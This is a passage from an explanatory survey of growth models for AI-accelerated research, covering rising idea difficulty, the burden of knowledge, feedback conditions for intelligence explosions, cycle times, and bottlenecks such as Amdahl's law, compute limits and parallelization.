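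AI's effect in this model depends on which part of the work it speeds up. Checking a million times as many recipes is equivalent to adding 20 ingredients, because 2^20 is about a million. For an economy that has already worked through 1,000 ingredients, that is a gain of 2 percent. Doubling the rate at which researchers work through new ingredients is far more valuable. In the simplest version, it eventually doubles the technology level, though it still doesn't raise the long-run growth rate. Jones writes the number of new ingredients evaluated each year as a constant times R^λ · N^φ, where φ measures how much earlier ingredients help with later ones. The difficulty exponent for technology is 1 − φ with an exponential tail, and twice that with the thinner tail of a normal distribution. AI would lower the exponent by raising φ, so that mastering one ingredient helped more with the next than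 it does now.

The offset works only for some distributions of quality. If the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, a combinatorial search makes growth accelerate without limit. If the tail is much thinner, as in the Gompertz distribution that demographers use for lifespans, the same search produces only linear progress. Jones also found a tail heavy enough to justify Romer's assumption that a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, but that tail would imply far more inequality in company size than economists observe.

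Patent counts offer a way to compare Jones's model with Kortum's. In Kortum's model, breakthroughs come from a heavy tail and are large, so a constant number per year is enough for steady growth, whereas in Jones's they come from a thin tail and are small, so the number has to keep rising. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but they received 186,000 in 2019, which does not. Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, so Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. Their number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than twentyfold over the century, but it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. On balance, this evidence favours Jones's model, in which new ideas are combinations of existing ones, but not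 strongly enough to settle whether the tail is heavy or thin.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody could evaluate 2^N recipes one by one. Jones replies that experts can dismiss most bad combinations immediately, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves, and that only the good ones take time to evaluate. If so, an AI filter has to improve on human judgment, which is already a very powerful filter, rather than on blind search.

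### The burden of knowledge

In the search models, researchers already know enough to recognise a good technique. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) argues that acquiring this knowledge is a growing burden, because the more earlier researchers discovered, the more new ones have to learn before they can add to it. They can train for longer, which leaves less time for research, or they can specialise, which makes them dependent on colleagues.

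Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, tested this with American patent records and the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. Between 1975 and 1999 the average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. Fields with more earlier patents had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors were no older at their first patent. Jones argues that people choose careers partly by what they will earn after training, so no field can demand much more schooling than the others, and fields with more patents divide the knowledge among more people.

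In a recorded talk for the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones described newer evidence from *The Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* by Hill and colleagues. They measured how far each paper or patent departed from its authors' previous work, on a scale from 0 (the same territory) to 1 (completely new territory). The further researchers moved, the less impact their work had on average. This penalty existed in the 1970s, but it was steeper in the 1990s and steeper still in the 2010s, as one would expect if expertise were getting narrower. Some of the penalty may arise because researchers whose own topic has stalled have more reason to move.

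In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in the same way as a shortage of good ideas. He allows that the burden might be the underlying cause of rising difficulty or an extra drag on top of it. How much AI could achieve depends on which is right. Suppose a researcher trains until 30 and retires at 65. An AI tutor that saved five years of training would lengthen the research career by a seventh, a modest fixed speed-up. At the rate Jones measured, rising training requirements would cancel that gain in about 76 years. But if an AI system held the relevant knowledge, so that each generation no longer had to learn more than the last, it would remove the burden's share of β and so raise long-run growth.

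Jones sees some reason for optimism because AI models train on text from every field and so are not limited to one person's narrow expertise. He cites GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as chemists already knew. He adds that choosing a promising direction is often only the start of a research project.

Other explanations of rising cost don't depend on how much a person can learn. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher attributed it to the need for ever more powerful instruments. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) summarises work by Klüppel and Knott (2023), who found no sign that ideas were running out and whose estimates correspond to a β slightly below zero. Klüppel and Knott suspect that companies have become worse at managing research. If they are right, better tools would have a lasting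 effect on growth, but Klüppel and Knott would have to explain why chips, crops and medicines have all needed more and more research.

### Models that put AI into the search

Almeida and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could enter the idea production function. It could make each researcher more productive, add to the effective number of researchers, or make past discoveries more useful for new ones. Only the last changes the exponent β. Much recent theory is hard to interpret on this point because economists often choose β for convenience before adding AI to their models.

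Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a guide through spaces of combinations too large for people to search. They divide research into four stages, which are generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. In their model, overall productivity is the product of the productivities of the four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps mainly with the design stage. The researchers expect human judgment to remain important where data are scarce.

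They then put this total into Romer's equation, so a better guide raises growth permanently. With a positive β, the same guide would have only a level effect. The permanent effect comes from Romer's equation, which their account of AI as a guide does not require. They chose this form partly to keep growth rates steady, since models of combinatorial search can easily produce explosive growth.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) model the burden of knowledge. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge, and human researchers use the condensed version to come up with new ideas. Research productivity is highest when they receive an intermediate amount, because too little leaves them short of material and too much overwhelms them. When condensing, AI may discard knowledge that would have been useful elsewhere. Their example of such knowledge is the grooved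 surface that engineers designed for space shuttle runways, which later made highways safer.

They call the result an AI trap. When researchers have somewhat less condensed knowledge than would be ideal, faster improvement in AI reduces it further, and each researcher achieves less. When they have even less than that, or more than the ideal, faster improvement makes them more productive. Growth does not fall even in the trap, because more people in the model move into research. In the long run, the technology level grows at q/ν, where q is the rate at which AI improves and ν measures how quickly knowledge accumulates as technology advances. If AI improves by 1 percent a year and ν is 0.5, growth is 2 percent a year.

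In this model, AI speeds up research by an amount that keeps growing for reasons the model doesn't explain. If AI stopped improving, knowledge would accumulate until researchers were overwhelmed again, and growth would die away. A single better AI system therefore has only a level effect, with no lasting increase in the growth rate. The model also assumes that only people can create new ideas, which is out of date now that AI systems produce original results.

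Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, study whether AI leads companies to combine ideas from distant fields. Such combinations fail more often but are worth more when they succeed, and AI helps with them most. But AI also helps competitors replace successful products sooner, which reduces the reward for risky projects. In the main simulation, companies combine increasingly distant ideas until AI does about 80 percent of research tasks, then shift back towards safer combinations. Growth keeps rising because innovations come more often. With other settings, the shift back begins at 25 percent and growth starts to fall at about 70 percent.

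These percentages come from illustrative settings and are not forecasts. The model also cannot show whether AI changes the difficulty exponent β, which is zero from the start, as in Romer's model, because the odds of success do not fall as knowledge accumulates. The model does offer a reason why m might be smaller than the technology alone would suggest, which is that competition affects what companies choose to look for.

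### Telling a multiplier from a change in the exponent

A fixed speed-up and a lower exponent look the same when a new tool arrives, since both raise research productivity, but their effects differ as the technology advances. On a chart of research productivity against the technology level, with logarithmic scales on both axes, a fixed speed-up moves the line up without changing its slope, while a lower exponent makes the line less steep.

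The difference takes time to show. With a β of 3.1, a 10 percent improvement in technology reduces research productivity by 26 percent. If AI halved the exponent, the reduction would be 14 percent. At recent rates, the American economy takes five to six years to improve by 10 percent, and measurement errors over such a short period could easily hide the difference.

Tools that improve every year because of outside work would also flatten the line. One way to distinguish this from a change in the exponent would be to give the same version of a tool to researchers at successive stages of a technology and measure how quickly the cost of each further step rises. Another would be to compare two fields that use the same tools but advance at different speeds. Outside improvement depends on time, so it should raise productivity by about the same percentage each year in both fields. The benefit of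 a change in the exponent grows with a field's progress, so the faster field should gain more each year.

The rate at which a laboratory sets records can show whether the pool it searches is improving, without an estimate of the shape of the tail. A laboratory that has searched an unchanging pool with constant effort for 20 years sets records at a rate of 0.05 a year. A tool that makes its search ten times as fast immediately raises the rate to 0.5. Twenty years later, the laboratory has made eleven times as many draws in total as it had when the tool arrived, and the rate has fallen back to about 0.045. If the rate instead stayed near 0.5 with the same tool and staff, the pool would have to be improving along with the laboratory's discoveries.

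## Growth theory: speed-ups that grow with the progress they produce

In the growth models described so far, any improvement in research tools came from work outside the field. When a field's own progress improves its tools or pays for more researchers, each advance makes the next one harder but also increases the effort that goes into it. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

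### When progress adds to research effort

Suppose research effort is proportional to A^η, where A is the technology level and η measures how strongly progress feeds back into effort. Doubling A then doubles research effort if η is 1 and raises it by about 41 percent if η is 0.5. An η of 1 is a natural assumption if A is the efficiency of AI software and AI does all the research, because halving the computing power each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many.

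Replacing R with A^η in the idea production function gives

growth of A = δ · A^(λη − β)

Doubling the technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λη) because of the extra effort, and divides it by 2^β because of the extra difficulty. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio

r = λη/β

Growth accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

This matches the earlier definition of r as the number of times research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When λ is 1, A^β grows linearly with cumulative effort, so doubling cumulative effort eventually doubles A^β. A then doubles 1/β times, and research capacity, which is proportional to A^η, doubles η/β times. If λ is below 1, the same argument works with R^λ in place of R, which accounts for duplicated work.

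If growth starts at a rate g0 and r is not exactly 1, the level after t years is

A = A0 · [1 + (β − λη) · g0 · t]^(1/(β − λη))

When r is below 1, this is a power law with exponent 1/(β − λη). Without feedback the exponent would be 1/β, so weak feedback makes the curve steeper but does not stop the growth rate from falling. When r is above 1, β − λη is negative, and the square bracket shrinks until it reaches zero at

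t* = 1/[(λη − β) · g0]

At that date the formula gives an infinite level of technology, which mathematicians call a singularity.

The table shows four technologies that start at level 1 and grow at 10 percent a year at first, with λ and β both equal to 1.

| r | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Growth rate in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.3% |
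| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 3.2 | 16 | 256 | infinite | 20% |

A machine that improves itself can have any of the last three values of r, so self-improvement alone doesn't imply an explosion. The values are also hard to tell apart early on. After ten years, the technology with an r of 1.25 is only 16 percent ahead of the one growing exponentially.

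A fixed speed-up raises g0 and leaves r unchanged, but its effect depends on r. Without feedback, tools that triple research productivity eventually make the technology in this example three times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. If r is 0.5, they make it nine times as advanced, because early gains speed up further research. In both cases, the long-run growth rate stays the same. If r is exactly 1, the same tools triple the growth rate permanently, and if r is 1.25, they bring the singularity forward from year 40 to year 13.

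Human population growth reinforced itself for most of recorded history, because more people meant more inventors, whose farming methods fed still more people. Davidson and colleagues give approximate dates for each doubling since the year 0, when there were about 200 million people. The first doubling took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40. Several researchers fitted this history with curves that reach infinity at a finite date, but the population has been below those curves since about 1970. A model of this kind can describe centuries of growth fairly well and still fail long before the date when it reaches infinity.

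### From Good's argument to automated research

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines. In this notation, his argument shows that η is above zero, but not that λη is larger than β.

Ray Solomonoff put the idea into equations twenty years later. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes his model, which starts when AI reaches roughly human ability in computer science. Each year, the community of human and AI computer scientists grows by the computing power that the AI budget buys. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and improves faster as the community grows.

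If the budget initially buys AI equal to the entire human community each year, the community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. This singularity takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21.5 years with a hundredth, so cutting spending by 99 percent delays it by only about 17 years.

This result depends on β being zero, which Solomonoff, like Romer, assumed. If β were 1, the same equations would give exponential growth, with computing power eventually doubling about every 20 months on the largest budget. If β were above 1, they would give power-law growth.

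Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) moved the discussion towards this question. Yudkowsky asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. The ratio r is one way to measure those returns, if a single number can represent the system's ability.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to a whole economy. Machines do a share f of the tasks in research and a share α of the tasks in producing goods, and the number of human researchers is constant. Better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more machines, and some of those machines do research. In the long run, the stock of machines grows as A^(1/(1 − α)), so η is f/(1 − α). In the simplest version of the model, growth explodes if

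r = f / [(1 − α) · β] > 1

Partial automation can be enough. If machines do half the tasks in both research and production, and β is 0.5, then r is 2. The proof in the published chapter contains an error. Charles Jones has marked it on the copy on his website, and he credits Philip Trammell with finding it and supplying a correct proof.

The condition is much harder to meet with the American economy's β of 3.1. Suppose machines do a third of production tasks, roughly in line with capital's share of income. Even if they also did all research, r would be only 0.48, and growth would jump when machines took over research and then slow again. For r to exceed 1, machines would also have to do more than two thirds of production. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in the 2025 revision of their survey that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one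 by itself.

Aghion and colleagues also consider automation whose pace doesn't depend on the progress it produces. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Effective research effort then grows exponentially, as it does when outside work steadily improves the tools, so growth is permanently higher but doesn't accelerate.

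They are cautious about how far AI could reduce β. AI might lift the burden of knowledge, which they describe as a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond".

### Links between software, chips and the economy

A single β for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. Chips have improved quickly for decades with a β of about 0.2, and better chips help research in every field that uses computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. The feedback is partly technological, since better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and partly economic, since higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the combined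 strength of the two kinds of feedback outweighs diminishing returns.

A simplified network with both kinds of feedback illustrates the condition. AI research capacity is software efficiency times chip performance times the number of chips. Suppose this capacity rises by 1 percent. In a field where AI does a share f of the research, effective effort rises by f percent, and the field can advance by f/β percent before rising difficulty cancels the gain.

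Advances in software and chips add to AI capacity directly. Advances in other technology add to it through the economy. Technology that is 1 percent better eventually raises output, and with it the number of chips that companies can afford, by 1/(1 − α) percent, where α is capital's share of income, about a third. AI that does a share of ordinary work also raises output. With S for software, H for chips, G for general technology and Y for ordinary production, growth explodes if

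f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/[(1 − α) · β_G] + f_Y > 1

The left-hand side is the percentage by which AI capacity rises for each initial 1 percent increase, after the effects have passed once through the network. If it is above 1, each round produces a larger increase than the last. If it is below 1 and the number of human researchers is constant, growth slows to a power law.

The table uses a β of 0.2 for chips, 3.1 for general technology and 1 for software. The software figure is a round number near the middle of a wide range of estimates.

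| Where AI does the work | Return per 1% with full automation | Share of the work needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1.00% | 100% (borderline) |
| Chip research only | 5.00% | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6.00% | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.48% | 13% |
| All of these except chip research | 2.48% | 40% |

The low thresholds come mostly from chips, which account for 5 of the 7.48 percentage points. If chip progress became harder as transistors approached physical limits, raising β for chips to 0.4, the threshold for chip research alone would double to 40 percent, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 20 percent. Doubling β for software instead would raise the threshold for automation everywhere only to 14 percent. As before, uncertainty about λ matters less, because the condition depends only on the ratio of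 λ to β.

These thresholds may seem too low, given how long computers have been doing research tasks. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War while economic growth has, if anything, slowed. In the simplified network, if computers had done 13 percent of research work throughout, that improvement alone would have raised effective research effort 27-fold; at 5 percent, the increase would have been about 3.5-fold. Perhaps computers did only a small share of the work that mattered, or perhaps the formula overstates the gain because it assumes that more computing can always make up for a fixed number of people. Bottlenecks in research would break that assumption, although Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

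They also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified network, the same shares give a return of 1.32 percent for each 1 percent put in. Software contributes 1 percentage point, chips 0.25, and general research and production the remaining 0.07.

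The small amount of automation outside software matters because software on its own is at the borderline. With a β of 1 and AI doing all the research, better software raises the productivity and the difficulty of software research by the same proportion, so software's growth rate depends only on the amount of computing power. If computing power is constant, software improves exponentially. If human engineers keep making chips better at a steady rate, software's growth rate itself rises exponentially but stays finite. Once AI also does some of the chip research, faster progress in software speeds up progress in chips, which speeds up software further, and the equations reach a singularity.

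An estimate such as six years depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose software starts by improving 2.5-fold a year, the average pace at which GPT-2's training time has fallen since 2019, with a β of 1 and no help from other sectors. The formula for t* gives a singularity after about five years if r is 1.2, and after 21 years if r is 1.05. No current method measures r accurately enough to tell those two values apart. The starting pace also matters: the American economy, growing 1.72 percent a year with a β of 3.1, would take 94 years to reach a singularity even if r were 1.2.

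The returns from separate feedback loops add together, so a combination of loops can accelerate even when none of them would alone. In their 2025 research note, Davidson and colleagues estimated, as a rough personal judgment, that without human restrictions software progress had about an even chance of accelerating by itself once AI did the research. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent if AI also improved chip technology, and to 90 percent if AI and robots built the chips.

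### How long each cycle takes

All of these equations assume that an improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, developers have to train a new AI model before it can do any research, and manufacturers have to build a factory before it can make better chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines how this delay changes the mathematics. Its central quantity is the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. (The paper uses the letter r for a different quantity, equal to 1 + λη − β in the notation here.)

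If researchers working on the technology with an r of 1.25 in the first table receive improved tools only once a year, the technology reaches 12 times its starting level in year 20, compared with 16 times with continuous improvement, and 97 times in year 30, compared with 256. In year 40, when the continuous formula gives infinity, it is at about 4,400 times its starting level and due to grow by another 82 percent over the following year. Growth continues to accelerate, and in the long run each cycle multiplies the total number of doublings since the start by r, an increase of 25 percent. But the level is finite at every date, because only a finite number of cycles have taken place and each adds a finite amount.

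A fixed cycle time therefore leaves the threshold at r = 1 but changes what happens above it. Progress still grows faster than any exponential, but without a singularity. In models without delays, such growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases between exponential growth and a singularity. Ray Kurzweil argued for one of these cases on the grounds that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size. When cycles take a fixed time, such growth is the normal result of strong feedback.

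A singularity requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period, and the level to grow without limit over those cycles. If both conditions hold, a singularity occurs regardless of the size of each gain. Cycle times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get shorter without limit, but their sum is infinite, so no amount of progress per cycle will produce a singularity. Cycle times of 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64 years, so adding a single unit per cycle is enough to make the level infinite by then.

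Cycle times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. They range from seconds for an AI agent rewriting its own instructions and tools, to months for a new method of training models, to decades for a new generation of chipmaking equipment. The shortest cycles leave most of the system unchanged, so their gains probably run out quickly. AI could greatly shorten the longer ones, but training runs, experiments and construction would presumably still take some minimum time.

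Suppose the first cycle takes six months, each later cycle is 10 percent shorter, and every cycle improves the technology 1.5-fold. If cycles could keep getting shorter without limit, infinitely many would fit into five years. If a cycle can't take less than a month, cycles reach that minimum after 17 rounds and 50 months, when the technology is about 1,000 times better than at the start. From then on it grows exponentially, but at 130-fold a year, compared with just over twofold at the start. That pace continues only if each cycle produces the same percentage gain. If r fell below 1, the gains would shrink and progress would slow to a power law.

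*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out a similar path in four phases. Progress begins at the exponential rate set by human researchers and accelerates as AI shortens the cycles. It then settles into a much faster exponential when the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as the technology nears a ceiling. Growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity, though an observer who saw only the accelerating phase might expect one. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, its level would rise roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Measurements over a limited period can't establish whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on how r and the cycle times behave later.

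Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 percent. METR's "time horizon", which tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, could also become infinite for the kinds of task in METR's test while the models still lacked other abilities, such as learning from experience.

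Cycle times are easier to observe than r, at least for the companies that train the models. The Forethought paper suggests requiring leading AI laboratories to report their cycle times, particularly for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

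## Models of bottlenecks: how large a total speed-up can be

Most of the equations so far treat research effort as a single quantity that AI can increase without limit. But a research project consists of many tasks, and AI speeds up some far more than others. The tasks it speeds up least cap the total gain, so how much AI can accelerate research depends on how low that cap is and whether it rises as AI takes over more of the work.

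### Fixed proportions

Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight months of work that AI can do and two months of laboratory tests that it can't. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 months, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 4.8. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the tests still take two months, so the project can never go more than five times as fast. In general,

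speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

where f is the share of the original time that the faster tasks took and S is how many times faster they become. As S grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science, with an example in which 40 percent of the work becomes 90 times as fast and the whole goes only about 65 percent faster.

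A laboratory that can reassign its staff faces the same limit. If AI takes over the work of 80 of its 100 researchers, those 80 can join the other 20, which puts five times as many people on the remaining tasks. If each advance needs a fixed amount of every task, the laboratory's output rises at most fivefold.

In the growth models, this limit is the largest value m can take for a given share of automated work. With a β of 3.1, a fivefold speed-up across all American research would eventually make the economy 68 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, putting it about 30 years ahead.

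### When tasks can partly replace one another

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. A laboratory with unlimited computer simulations could run fewer physical tests by choosing them more carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution (σ) to measure how readily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of machines, companies raise their ratio of machines to workers by half a percent, and if σ is 0, they keep the ratio fixed.

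When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and an unlimited amount of one still produces a limited total. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can replace the other entirely. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks with unlimited productivity while human researchers concentrate on the rest. Tadepalli shows that when σ is below 1, the most that research can then speed up is

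ceiling = [1/(1 − f)]^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 625 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The case of 0.5 can be checked by hand because total output is then the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which is the reciprocal of their average reciprocal. If 80 percent of tasks are automated and have infinite output, they add nothing to the average reciprocal. The other 20 percent have five times as many people as before, so they add 0.2 times 1/5, or 0.04, and the reciprocal of 0.04 is 25. Moving people to the remaining tasks accounts for one factor of five, and the unlimited output of the automated tasks accounts for the other.

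### Benjamin Jones's framework

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. His model describes a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Machines and other non-labour costs make up about a third of research spending in official American and OECD figures. His main examples use a σ of 0.5 and assume that machines already do half of all research tasks.

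| Change | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 |
| They do so at only half of their present tasks | 1.44 |
| Machines as good as today's take over all human tasks | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of the tasks that people now do. If machines took over 60 percent of those tasks, they would have to become about a hundred times as productive as they are now to reach a tenfold speed-up. At 80 percent, they would have to become about ten times as productive. AI confined to a data centre, however capable, would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up in any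 field where more than half of the human work has to happen outside a computer. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design than in drug development or particle physics.

The value of 0.5 for σ comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who analysed hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that σ was about 0.5 in the typical field. They compared research teams made up of different people, so applying their figure to machines is an extrapolation.

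Jones also points to statistical software, which takes seconds to run an analysis that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Yet economics has not obviously advanced ten times as fast since the software arrived. In his San Francisco Fed talk, Jones sums this up as "Bottlenecks kill infinities", though he concedes that progress in economics is hard to measure. Rising difficulty could also explain the apparent lack of acceleration, so the example is weak evidence about σ.

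The speed-ups in the table are also only initial ones, as Jones acknowledges. He points out that raising growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, a 1.44-fold increase, would make people about 50 times as rich in 150 years, but that requires the faster growth to last. With a β of 3.1, a fixed speed-up of the same size would eventually raise the level of technology by only about 12 percent.

### Weak links in past automation

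Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examine how bottlenecks have affected the whole American economy. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. One reason is that studies of capital and labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model these values are upper limits for σ between tasks. Another is that computers' share of national income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

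In Jones and Tonetti's model, a company switches a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In the private business sector, the difference is at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, but existing machines had still improved as they did, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The gains from better machines on a fixed set of tasks soon reached a limit, and most growth came from automating more tasks.

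The estimate relies on an AI research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated them in each decade. In the private business sector, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation spread half as fast as the tool reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main result no longer holds. With a σ of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth is at least 57 percent.

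Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of AI becoming infinitely productive at everything software now does, which accounts for about 2 percent of the economy. Output would rise by 2 percent if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share that goes to cognitive work, would raise output by half at a σ of 0.5 and by less than a fifth at 0.3. Benjamin Jones's model gives a larger gain, 2.25-fold, for a third of research spending at a σ of 0.5, because the laboratory in his model moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti keep people and machines in their existing tasks.

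Jones and Tonetti's full model lets automation speed up research, which leads to further automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the model assumes is 0.5 percent a year. In the slower scenario, the economy looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not those last tasks can be automated.

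### Experiments and computing power

In AI research, the most obvious bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but testing their ideas still takes computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

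Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI can fully replace human AI researchers. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when β is less than λ, the same condition as with no bottleneck. If σ is exactly 1, β must be less than λ multiplied by the weight of thinking in research. If thinking and computing power count equally, that means β must be less than half of λ. If σ is below 1, computing power caps research effort, and progress accelerates only if β is negative. They find a negative β implausible because progress would then accelerate even with a constant team of human researchers.

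To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the amount of research computing per employee with the cost of an employee relative to the cost of computing. If companies buy much more computing per employee when computing gets relatively cheaper, computing and employees are substitutes. The comparison gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

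In their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of raw computing power. They reason that researchers may have to test ideas on models close to the largest size, which has grown. If the price of computing halves while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to employees, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research requires experiments and employees in fixed proportions.

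The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used to train models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant and could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also makes the second estimate depend entirely on changes in employee numbers, because the training figures appear on both sides of the equation.

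One of the two main replies to the idea that experiments will hold AI research back is that more efficient software can also reduce the computing that experiments need. Suppose a company keeps its test models at a fixed standard, and each doubling of efficiency halves the computing needed both to run an AI researcher and to test an idea. The amount of thinking and the number of experiments then double together, so neither holds the other back and σ no longer matters. This works only while small or fixed-standard experiments remain informative about the newest models.

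The other reply is that better researchers learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose promising experiments, and expresses this ability as a multiplier on computing power. The multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points that models gained on an index of general AI capability. If this trend continues, the share of simulations in which better choices alone cause runaway acceleration rises from 51 to 88 percent in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to increase total research output by less than it speeds up the human tasks, because labour is only one input to research.

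### How many researchers can work at once

The difficulty of doing research in parallel would still limit progress even if AI could do every research task and computing power were plentiful. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many cars, since it can build a second copy of its factory. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that research is different, because a second team that repeats the first team's work only makes the same discovery again, which is worth almost nothing. Doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

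The standard idea production function allows for some of this through the parallel-work exponent λ. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 41 percent faster, and a hundredfold acceleration takes 10,000 times as many researchers. But the function still allows any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

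Trammell therefore adds a separate input he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes simultaneously. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, either the number of researchers or the parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer, limits effective research effort.

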